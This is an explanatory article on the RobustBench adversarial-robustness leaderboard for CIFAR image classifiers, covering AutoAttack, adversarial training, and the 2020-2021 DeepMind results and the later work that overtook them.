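# Sven Gowal and DeepMind's adversarial robustness results on the RobustBench leaderboard

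## What RobustBench measures and how

RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers, programs that give a picture a label such as "deer" or "truck". A classifier's score is the share of test pictures it still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them slightly to cause a mistake. Researchers at Tübingen, Lausanne, Princeton and Purdue launched RobustBench in 2020.

Sven Gowal is a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In 2020 and 2021, his group's classifiers took first place in the RobustBench rankings for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard image collections, and nobody passed them until 2023. The group measured its progress with the same test that RobustBench uses, so the value of that progress depends on how the test works.

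### Adversarial examples and the two threat models

The name "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which showed that changes too small to see could alter a network's prediction almost arbitrarily. The same altered images often fooled other networks, even ones trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to the largely linear way networks process their input, because tiny changes to thousands of values can add up to a large change in the output. Theorists are still studying the problem. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with the standard illustration, a photograph of a panda and a near-identical copy that the network misclassifies.

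The CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench includes one classifier with no special protection against attacks. It correctly labels 94.78% of the test images when they are unaltered and 0.0% when they are attacked.

CIFAR-10 holds 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers, which RobustBench scales to the range 0 to 1. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes, which makes it harder.

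A score under attack means little without a threat model, which specifies what changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. On RobustBench the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including all its parameters. The allowed changes come in two versions, each with its own table. Under the L-infinity threat model, each colour value may change by at most 8/255, or 8 of its 255 steps. Under the L2 threat model, the attacker may spread the change over the image in any way, as long as its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is at most 0.5. The DeepMind papers write this limit as 128/255.

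The L-infinity and L2 tests each allow changes that the other forbids, so percentages from the two tables are not comparable. Moving all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 that the L-infinity rule allows produces a change with an L2 length of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. Spread evenly, the L2 limit allows only about 2.3 steps of 1/255 per value, but it also allows an attacker to move a single value by 127 steps, which the L-infinity rule forbids. The documentation of the *RobustBench* software, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists two versions of one ordinary-sized network from the same 2019 code library, at 69.24% in the L2 table and 49.25% in the L-infinity table.

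### Why the score is an upper bound

Write $f(x)_c$ for the score that classifier $f$ gives to class $c$ on image $x$, and $\Delta$ for the set of allowed changes. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define robust accuracy as the fraction of images on which the classifier is right for every allowed change. Over $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$ this is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_c f(x_i+\delta)_c = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta\in\Delta\Big],$$

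where the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

The difficulty is that the proof must cover every altered image. Even if the attacker moves values only by whole steps, the L-infinity rule allows up to 17 settings for each of 3,072 values, so the number of possible altered images has about 3,780 digits. Some methods avoid trying them all. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented one for networks of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. Each unit is either on or off, so a naive proof about a network with $n$ units may have to split into $2^n$ cases. Their method avoids many of these in practice, but they also showed that the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Their test networks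 had 300 units each, and the classifiers on RobustBench are far too big for this method.

So the ranking relies on attacks. Finding one change to an image that makes the model misclassify it proves that the model isn't robust on that image, but if an attack fails, a better one might still have succeeded. The measured robust accuracy can therefore be too high but never too low.

Certified methods instead prove that no allowed change can fool the classifier on a given image. They give a lower bound on robust accuracy, usually a very loose one. For one small network in the CIFAR-10 table, the two bounds are close, and RobustBench lists a proven lower bound of 32.24% and a measured upper bound of 32.64%. But that network labels only 44.73% of the unaltered images correctly, which helps explain why the networks at the top of the table are very different from it.

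### AutoAttack

A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is, so the ranking's reliability depends on the choice of attack. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*) designed to run without tuning by the user. *Less is more*, a paper from the University of Cagliari, calls it the most used evaluation framework.

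Two of the four attacks refine an older one, projected gradient descent (PGD). It works on a loss, a number that grows as the classifier gets worse at the image; the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. Under the L-infinity rule PGD goes as follows:

1. Start from a random change $\delta$ within the allowed set.
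2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each of the 3,072 values whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull any value that has gone beyond the limit back to it (the "projection").
5. Return to the second step, a set number of times.

In one line,

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}_\Delta\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\, \ell(f(x+\delta),y))\big).$$

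Croce and Hein found two weaknesses in PGD, one of which is its fixed step size. Their replacement, APGD, starts with a step size of twice the perturbation limit and checks its progress at set iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent updates raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising, APGD halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

The other weak point is cross-entropy. When a classifier is almost certain of its answer, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. A model's designers can bring this about without making the model any more robust: multiplying all its scores by a large constant changes no decision and drives the certainty up. Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published model whose gradients were zero almost everywhere. Dividing its scores by a constant was enough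 to make PGD work again. Their own remedy is a loss called the difference of logits ratio,

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

in which $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiply every score by a thousand and the ratio stays the same.

AutoAttack runs its attacks in a fixed order, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

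- APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 iterations.
- APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class at a time. It tries nine classes, which on CIFAR-10 means all the wrong ones.
- FAB, also with nine target classes. It searches for the shortest change that crosses into the target class, and the attack counts as a success if that change is within the limit.
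- Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2019). It makes random alterations and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients at all, only the scores that the classifier returns, and it may query the classifier 5,000 times.

An image that withstands everything has by then gone through 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries.

A short log in the software documentation shows how the score is calculated. Croce and colleagues took 50 test images, of which a well-known 2019 model labelled 46 correctly. Cross-entropy APGD made the model mislabel 19 of these. The DLR version then ran on the remaining 27 and succeeded on one more, which left 26 of 50, or 52%. On the full set of 10,000 images, the same model scores 59.53%. The targeted DLR attack alone lowers its accuracy to 59.54%, so the other three attacks add only one image. Using several attacks matters much more for other models,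 such as the one with vanishing gradients, which kept 79.67% accuracy under cross-entropy APGD but 41.16% under the DLR version.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, nearly all from recent conference papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases the gap was more than ten percentage points. Before 2020, then, readers could not safely compare the robustness claims of two papers, which is the strongest argument for a common test, even if the test has flaws.

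### Rules of entry

RobustBench restricts which models it accepts because its fixed set of attacks is reliable only on models that don't interfere with it. Croce and colleagues set three conditions. A classifier must have gradients that are generally not zero, because three of the four attacks use gradients. It must always give the same output for the same input, since randomness makes the gradients noisy and makes it unclear what counts as a correct answer. And it may not run an optimisation procedure while classifying, because computing gradients through that procedure is impractical or takes a great deal of computation. They argue that defences that break these conditions often make attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust. They concede that the conditions may bias the ranking, but they preferred that to unreliable scores.

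Entrants must also have a public paper and provide the trained model, and the maintainers then repeat the evaluation themselves. A column in the table shows whether a model was trained on extra data, which gives a clear advantage. In practice, this column covers only real images from outside the benchmark, so models trained on millions of synthetic images are listed as using no extra data.

RobustBench has two safeguards for cases where AutoAttack overestimates a model's robustness. One is an automatic warning that flags an entry as potentially unreliable when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks reach. Square Attack has less information than those attacks, so it should rarely do better, and when it does by that much, the gradients are probably misleading. The score of the model that prompted this rule fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when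 the maintainers gave Square Attack more restarts.

The other safeguard is a column headed "best known robust accuracy". Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and the column records the lowest accuracy any attack has produced. RobustBench ranks models by this column. In the CIFAR-10 L-infinity table, the second-place model has a higher AutoAttack score than the leader (75.28% against 73.71%), but another attack lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10%. The DeepMind group also ran its own additional attack on its models, which lowered their robust accuracy by no more than 0.13 points.

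### How a classifier becomes robust

Nearly every model near the top of these tables owes its score to some form of adversarial training. Goodfellow and his co-authors had already trained networks on adversarial examples in 2014, using a single gradient step to make them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its present form as a problem with two layers:

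$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part finds the allowed change to image $x$ that increases the classifier's loss the most. The outer part adjusts the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to minimize the average loss on these worst cases. If the loss were small for every allowed change, no allowed attack could succeed.

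In practice, PGD approximates the exact maximum. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, used ten steps of 2/255 each for the L-infinity case, enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Training then updates the parameters on the altered image as if it were an ordinary training image. This takes a lot of computation, because each update needs ten passes through the network to build the attack and one more to learn from it.

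Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. This is good evidence but not proof. They had measured their CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy at about 46%, and the table now lists it at 44.04%. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images.

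TRADES is a variant that makes an uncomfortable trade-off explicit. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two parts: images that the classifier gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie so close to a decision boundary that an allowed change can push them across. To show that the two can conflict, they imagined a line cut into strips as wide as the attacker's reach, with labels that alternate from strip to strip. A perfect classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered points, yet an attacker can fool it on every one. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and no attack makes it worse. The TRADES loss has a term for each kind of error:

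$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\Delta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big).$$

The first term rewards correct answers on the unaltered image. The second uses $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to penalise any difference between the classifier's outputs with and without the change. The weight $\beta$ sets how much stability matters relative to clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images classified correctly.

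Weight averaging is simpler. During training the parameters $\theta$ jump about from step to step, so one keeps a second, smoothed copy $\theta'$ and updates it after every step by

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta'+(1-\tau)\theta.$$

With $\tau$ at 0.995, the copy $\theta'$ reflects roughly the last 200 training steps. Training continues on $\theta$, but the finished classifier uses $\theta'$. The technique was already common in ordinary image classification, where it improves accuracy on new images with almost no extra computation. Gowal and colleagues knew of no earlier study of its effect on robustness.

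## The DeepMind training experiments of 2020 and 2021

By October 2020, researchers had proposed many variants of adversarial training, but scores on CIFAR-10 had risen slowly for two years. Gowal and his colleagues knew of no systematic comparison of the variants, and published their own that month. They trained more than 150 robust models, mostly changing one factor at a time, and then combined the useful changes in a single large model. In 2021 the group changed the training images instead of the training procedure, and found larger gains.

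### The baseline and the extra attack

Most of the 2020 experiments start from the same network, WRN-28-10, a Wide ResNet with 28 layers, a width multiplier of 10 and 36 million parameters. Wide ResNets are a common type of image classifier. The group trained the network in two settings, one with only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and the other with an additional 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger collection of small pictures. The additional images had no CIFAR-10 labels, so an ordinary, non-robust classifier labelled them, a step known as pseudo-labelling.

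Over ten training runs, the baseline averaged 50.80% robust accuracy without external images and 58.41% with them, and the runs varied by about a quarter of a point. For every other configuration, the group trained two models and kept the one that did better on 1,024 held-out images. Differences of two or three tenths of a point between configurations therefore mean little.

To measure robustness, the group combined parts of AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, an attack that Gowal, Uesato and colleagues had introduced in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019). An ordinary PGD attack often tries to raise the score of whichever wrong class is currently closest to the correct one. This can make it fail even when a successful attack exists. Suppose that an image has a single adjustable value and that there are two wrong classes. Raising the value brings the first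 wrong class closer to the correct one, but never close enough within the allowed limit, while lowering it can give the second wrong class the highest score. An attack that starts where the first class is closer raises the value and fails. With two random starts, the attack succeeds 75% of the time.

MultiTargeted picks a different wrong class $t$ at each restart and maximizes only

$$z_t - z_y,$$

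the gap between that class's score and the correct one's. In the example it always succeeds. Gowal and colleagues proved that the same holds for any linear classifier, provided that the attack has at least one restart per wrong class and the set of allowed changes is convex. They also drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Where an adversarial example existed, ordinary PGD with two restarts found one in 96.16% of cases, but in only 92.39% when a single wrong class was within reach. Good classifiers tend to leave few wrong classes within reach, so ordinary PGD is weakest on the models that most need a strong test.

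The proof doesn't apply to deep networks, because they aren't linear. In practice, the attack still lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 model to 44.03%, almost exactly the figure that AutoAttack later produced.

In the 2020 experiments, one large model trained with a TRADES-like loss called MART kept 71.08% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD, but 60.63% against the full set of attacks.

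### One change at a time

Ordinary image classifiers rarely get worse on new images when trained for too long, but adversarially trained ones do, which affects all of these comparisons. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) called this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the share of test images that an attack could break fell to 43.2% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps). It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even as the model kept improving on attacked versions of its training images. The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the version of the model that did best on held-out images. Gowal and colleagues used it throughout.

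The table gives the change in robust accuracy, in percentage points, from each modification of the baseline.

| Change | CIFAR-10 images only | With external images |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES loss | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| Weight averaging | +1.41 | +0.73 |
| SiLU activation | +0.80 | +1.13 |
| Larger network (WRN-46-20) | +2.44 | +2.73 |
| A new selection of 500,000 external images | n/a | +0.71 |
| Seven external images for every three originals, instead of equal numbers | n/a | +0.95 |

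The TRADES result contradicts the claim by Rice's group that early stopping alone lets plain adversarial training match the newer methods. In their tests, plain training had an error rate of 43.2% and TRADES 43.4%. The DeepMind group also stopped early, used stronger attacks and still found TRADES ahead. But plain adversarial training nearly matched TRADES when the DeepMind group let the attacker make changes during training that were a fifth larger than the test allows. Its robust accuracy without external images rose to 51.81%, against 51.91% for TRADES.

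SiLU is a smooth replacement for the ReLU units inside the network. The gain of 0.80 percentage points comes from the paper's text, but the detailed results (51.40% against 50.80%) imply 0.60. Two other smooth functions, softplus and ELU, did worse than ReLU in both settings, so this experiment doesn't support earlier work that had suggested smooth units in general make networks more robust.

Larger networks were more robust, and adding depth seemed to help more than adding width. A network with 46 layers and width 15 took about as long to train as one with 28 layers and width 20, but scored 0.96 points higher without external images and 0.66 points higher with them.

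The external images themselves raised the baseline by 7.61 points, far more than any of these effects. The choice of images also mattered. The group scored the collection with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and kept the highest-scoring images in each class. The model reached 57.29% with 200,000 images, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. Gowal and colleagues concluded that beyond some point the additional pictures are too unlike CIFAR-10 to help. However, the drop between 500,000 and a million images is within the noise, and the million-image set gained 1.32 points when external images made up 70% of each batch, so the larger set may just have needed a different weighting.

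Doubling the training time lowered robust accuracy in both settings, and three popular ways of distorting training images made the models less robust. Rice's group had also found that such distortions did not improve on early stopping. The DeepMind group would overturn that conclusion within five months.

### The combined model

The group's final models used TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU activations and a WRN-70-16 network with 267 million parameters. The group kept the same settings for the other threat model and for CIFAR-100. The scores below are robust accuracies under AutoAttack.

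| Test | External images | Earlier best | DeepMind, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | no | 53.74% | 57.20% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | yes | 59.53% | 65.88% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | no | 69.24% | 74.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | yes | 72.91% | 80.53% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | no | 18.95% | 30.03% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | yes | 28.42% | 36.88% |

The group's CIFAR-10 results under L-infinity with external images allow a fairly clean separation of the gains from better training and from a bigger network, because the earlier best model was a WRN-28-10 and the group also trained one of that size. The group's WRN-28-10 reached 62.80% robust accuracy, so 3.27 of the 6.35 points gained came at equal model size, and the other 3.08 came from moving to a network with more than seven times as many parameters. The 3.27 points also include the effect of better external images. When the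 group trained the large model on the older selection of images instead, its robust accuracy was 0.81 points lower.

Without external images, most of the gain did not require a larger network. A WRN-34-20, the same architecture as the earlier best model, reached 56.86%, and the larger WRN-70-16 added only 0.34 points. The CIFAR-100 margins are less impressive than they look because both earlier models were ResNet-18s, which are far smaller networks.

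Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that a separate team discovered the benefit of weight averaging at the same time. They describe their result as an accumulation of small factors and remark in the introduction that fundamentally new techniques might be needed. The scores partly support this. Their best CIFAR-10 model labelled 91.10% of unaltered images correctly, but an attacker could still turn about a quarter of all test images from right to wrong.

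### CutMix and weight averaging

In the October 2020 results, external images raised the largest model's score by almost nine points. In March 2021, Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues asked in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* whether models could gain more robustness from the original 50,000 images. Rebuffi and Gowal contributed equally.

The group started from the observation that robust overfitting disappeared when training included 500,000 external images. Without them, it affected even the averaged model, because a running average of models that are getting worse eventually gets worse too. The group hypothesized that weight averaging helps most when robust accuracy holds steady late in training, so it needed a way to keep robust accuracy from declining without using external images.

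CutMix replaces a rectangular patch of one training image with a patch from another. Used alone, it gave about the same best robust accuracy during training as the standard treatment, small random shifts of the image, which is why earlier studies had dismissed such methods. But with CutMix the accuracy no longer fell after its peak. When the group added weight averaging, a WRN-28-10 reached 57.50% with CutMix and 54.44% with the standard treatment. Both figures are averages of ten runs that varied by less than half a point, so this is one of the best-supported gains in the series. A WRN-70-16 with CutMix reached 60.07%.

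*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up from that November, explains why averaging a model's parameters can improve robustness. It compared three snapshots of one model from a CutMix training run. All three had about the same robust accuracy, but they made different mistakes. Of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot got an average of 888 wrong that the other two got right. Averaging the predictions of equally good classifiers that make different mistakes cancels some of the errors. Adversarially trained networks behave almost linearly around each image, and for a linear model, averaging the parameters is equivalent to averaging the predictions.

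The best averaging lengths fit this account. With standard shifts, Rebuffi and colleagues got the best result at $\tau = 0.9925$, which averages over roughly the last 133 training steps. Longer averages included too many models that had already deteriorated. With CutMix, the best value was 0.999, the highest they tried, which averages over about 1,000 steps.

MixUp, which blends two whole images, worked less well than CutMix. It prevented the decline but gained only 0.91 points over the standard treatment. The group suspects that blending destroys fine detail that a robust classifier needs, whereas CutMix leaves that detail intact within each patch.

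CutMix also helped when external images were available, but only in a large network. It lowered the WRN-28-10's score from 63.05% to 62.06% but raised the WRN-70-16's from 65.88% to 66.56%, the highest CIFAR-10 L-infinity score in the group's 2020 and 2021 papers.

The March paper also added images from a generative model, a program that learns from a set of pictures to produce new ones like them. Combining a million of these with CutMix brought the WRN-70-16 to 64.20% with no external data. Under the L2 threat model, the same combination reached 80.38%, just short of the 80.53% the group had reached with external images in 2020.

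### Training on generated images

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, developed this second idea into a paper of its own in October 2021. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a generative model and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the original training images only.
2. Draw a large number of new images from the generative model and let the ordinary classifier label them.
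3. Train the robust classifier on a mixture of original and generated images.

The last step minimizes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \hat D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),g(x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the standard adversarial training loss on the original set $D$. The second is the same loss on images from the generator $\hat D$, with the ordinary classifier's label $g(x)$ instead of a true label. The weight $\alpha$ is the share of original images, so $\alpha=1$ gives standard adversarial training.

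Training on generated images helps although the generator was trained only on the same 50,000 images. Even a very crude generator worked. For each class, the group fitted a Gaussian distribution, a multidimensional bell curve, to the 5,000 training images and drew random pictures from it. These pictures were extremely blurry, but training on a mix of 80% originals and 20% generated pictures raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points, about as much as TRADES or weight averaging had added.

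Gowal and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. They prove that generated images can replace real ones for a network of unlimited capacity if the labelling classifier is right about realistic images, the generator doesn't produce images that are adversarial for that classifier, and every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing. The proof doesn't require every generated image to be realistic, so it shows that blurry images can help. It doesn't predict how much they help real networks, which have limited capacity and benefit when generated images resemble the true ones. In practice, the labels also don't have to be as accurate as the theorem requires. With a labelling classifier that was only 74.47% accurate, a WRN-70-16 reached 59.83% robust accuracy, compared with 57.14% without generated images.

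The group compared a million images from each of several generators, using a WRN-28-10, and found that better generators helped more. FID, a standard measure of image quality, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better.

| Source of extra images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 54.44% |
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% |
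| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% |

DDPM is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. It beat StyleGAN2 by 2.56 points despite a slightly worse FID, so this standard measure of image quality isn't enough to tell which generator is most useful. Gowal and colleagues suggest that diversity matters. They checked whether each generated image lay closest to a training image, a test image or another generated image; ideally each would happen a third of the time. DDPM came slightly closer to this than StyleGAN2 (42% of its images lay closest to another generated image, against 45%). That is thin evidence that diversity explains such a large gap, especially since they warn that their distance measure is inaccurate.

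A WRN-70-16 trained with a million DDPM images reached 63.58%. With 100 million it reached 66.10%, but the group also trained that model for five times as long, so the additional images may not account for the whole improvement. A small ResNet-18 trained in the same way scored 58.50%, higher than the WRN-70-16 had scored without generated images.

The method improved results much less on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The group used a limit of 4/255 and added five million generated images. A ResNet-152 improved from 44.44% to 45.30%, a gain of 0.86 points, and a smaller ResNet-50 gained only 0.18 points. After half as much training, the ResNet-152's gain had been 2.27 points, which suggests that the generated images helped partly by speeding up learning.

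The external images behind the group's highest scores came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which its maintainers had withdrawn because some categories were derogatory terms and some pictures were offensive. Anyone trying to match those scores would have had to keep using the withdrawn collection. The group put its generated images online as a substitute, and training on them gives about the same robust accuracy.

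Gowal and colleagues state that their best model, at 66.10%, beats every RobustBench entry that used external data. This is wrong if the group's own March model, which reached 66.56%, is counted. Their comparison omits that model and lists 65.87% as the highest score with external data. They say they included papers without peer review only if these were more than two months old, which would have excluded the March paper only if they had compiled the list that spring. In the abstract, they claim only that the results beat most earlier work that used external data. The 8.96-point improvement reported there is also relative to the October 2020 model. The gain over the 64.20% that the group had reached in March without external data was 1.90 points.

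## How later entries overtook the DeepMind models

DeepMind models led three tables (CIFAR-10 under each threat model, and CIFAR-100) from October 2020 until February 2023, when *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) took first place in all three. On CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, *Robust Principles* (Peng and colleagues, 2023) scored slightly higher later that year, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) scored higher again.

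The table below gives each leader's best known robust accuracy. The dates are those of the papers, and the models may have entered the ranking later.

| Table | Leader | Robust accuracy | Architecture | Added training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | DeepMind, October 2020 | 65.87% | WRN-70-16 | external |
| | DeepMind, March 2021 | 66.56% | WRN-70-16 | external |
| | Wang and colleagues, February 2023 | 70.69% | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated |
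| | Peng and colleagues, August 2023 | 71.07% | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated |
| | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 73.71% | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | DeepMind, October 2020 | 80.53% | WRN-70-16 | external |
| | DeepMind, March 2021 | 82.32% | WRN-70-16 | external |
| | Wang and colleagues, February 2023 | 84.97% | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | DeepMind, October 2020 | 36.88% | WRN-70-16 | external |
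| | Wang and colleagues, February 2023 | 42.66% | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated |

In March 2021 the DeepMind group replaced its own top model in both CIFAR-10 tables by adding CutMix to training with external images. On CIFAR-100 its October 2020 model stayed first throughout. In the L-infinity table for CIFAR-10, the model from another group that came closest was a December 2022 entry with 65.79%.

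### A better image generator

Wang and colleagues continued the DeepMind group's work on generated images. They started from a public implementation of the group's March 2021 recipe and replaced the DDPM images with images from EDM, a newer diffusion model that needs only about 20 steps per image. EDM's images had an FID of 1.82, compared with 3.28 for DDPM's.

The Wang team's model is most comparable to DeepMind's best model trained on generated images. Wang's team used half as many generated images, yet robust accuracy rose from 66.10% to 70.69% and clean accuracy from 88.74% to 93.25%. A bigger network or longer training can't explain the gain, because both models are WRN-70-16 networks trained for 2,000 epochs (rounds of 50,000 images) with the same batch size.

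The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generator, though. Wang's team used a version of EDM that generates images for a given class, so each image already has a label, whereas DeepMind used a classifier to label its generated images. The newer recipe also used a different ratio of original to generated images, one to four, and left out CutMix because it lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.81% in the team's tests.

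Their smaller experiments, on a WRN-28-10 with a million generated images, separate some of these factors. Images generated by class gave a score of 63.35%, compared with 62.45% for images generated without a class. Improving image quality helped much more when the images were poor. Stopping the generator after five steps produced poor images (an FID of 35.54) and a score of 57.78%. Ten steps lowered the FID to 2.48 and raised the score to 62.81%, and another ten steps added only 0.54 points.

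The number of generated images and the length of training interact. Over 400 epochs, increasing the number of generated images from one million to 50 million raised the score by 1.18 points. With 20 million images, extending training from 400 epochs to 2,400 raised it by 3.62 points. Without generated images, robust overfitting lowered the score from 54.37% to 45.29% by the end of a 400-epoch run. Much of the benefit of a large stock of generated images may come from being able to train longer without such a decline.

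Wang's team reached 65.54% robust accuracy on the large network with a million EDM images, training for half as many epochs as DeepMind. That was only 1.34 points more than DeepMind had reached with a million DDPM images. The gap grew to 4.59 points in the longest runs. Wang's team did not train the large network on DDPM images with their own recipe, so it is unclear how much of that gap is due to the generator.

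### Architecture and scale

Peng and colleagues changed the network's architecture. Their RaWideResNet includes squeeze-and-excitation modules, which strengthen or weaken parts of the network's internal signal depending on the image. Trained on the same number of generated images as Wang's model, it scored 0.38 points higher.

Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, asked how far scale alone could go. They fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. For this they trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, at several levels of image quality. With few exceptions, each network saw each image only once. One of their formulas is

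$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E',$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. $E'$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. Both $B'$ and $E'$ depend on the images' FID.

Training a network of size $N$ on $D$ images takes about $7{,}822\,ND$ arithmetic operations, compared with the usual estimate of $6ND$ for language models. Adversarial training accounts for part of this computation, since one update takes as much as 27 forward passes through the network, compared with three in ordinary training. On a fixed compute budget, a larger network means fewer images. The budget is best split when making the network 1% larger would lower the loss exactly as much as adding 1% more images. Under this formula, with good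 images, the best network size grows roughly as the 0.48 power of the budget and the best number of images as the 0.52 power. Four times the computation is therefore best spent on a network about twice as large and about twice as many images.

By this standard, Wang's network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson's team tested this by using the same amount to train a WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters instead of 267 million. It reached 71.59%, 0.90 points more than Wang's. The team also reports matching Wang's score with 20% less training computation. These results support the idea that Wang's network was too large, but the training data also changed. RobustBench lists 300 million generated images for the smaller model and 50 million for Wang's, and the wider choice of images could account for some of the improvement.

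To set the record of 73.71%, the team used more computation to train a WRN-94-16. It drew 100 million images from each of three generators and went through each set one and a half to two times, for a total of about 500 million training examples. Another of its models reached 71.7% after training only on generated images, although the generators had been trained on original CIFAR-10 images.

The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. The team's small test with human viewers gave a similar ceiling. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors available in 2024. The record model used a little over $10^{21}$, so the forecast extends the curve across almost nine orders of magnitude. I trust it much more as a warning about how much computation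 it takes to scale this recipe than as an estimate of the ceiling.

The curves also describe only WideResNets, and vision transformers have already done better. These networks cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained two of them on Wang's 50 million images. The smaller one had about a third as many parameters as Wang's WRN-70-16 and scored 71.31% after the same 2,000 epochs. The larger one reached 74.97% after 10,000 epochs. It also scored 86.06% under L2 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100, more than the leader of either table. Wu and colleagues report the 74.97% as a gain of 3.9 points over Peng's model, but the gain over Bartoldson's is 1.26 points.

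### The current ranks and what they mean

In the April 2026 copy of the CIFAR-10 L-infinity table, DeepMind models rank 11th to 13th, with robust accuracy of 66.56%, 66.10% and 65.87%. RobustBench ranks the group's best model seventh on CIFAR-100. In a May 2026 copy of the model list that Croce and colleagues publish with their software, DeepMind models rank fourth to seventh under L2, and the L-infinity leaders are the same as in April.

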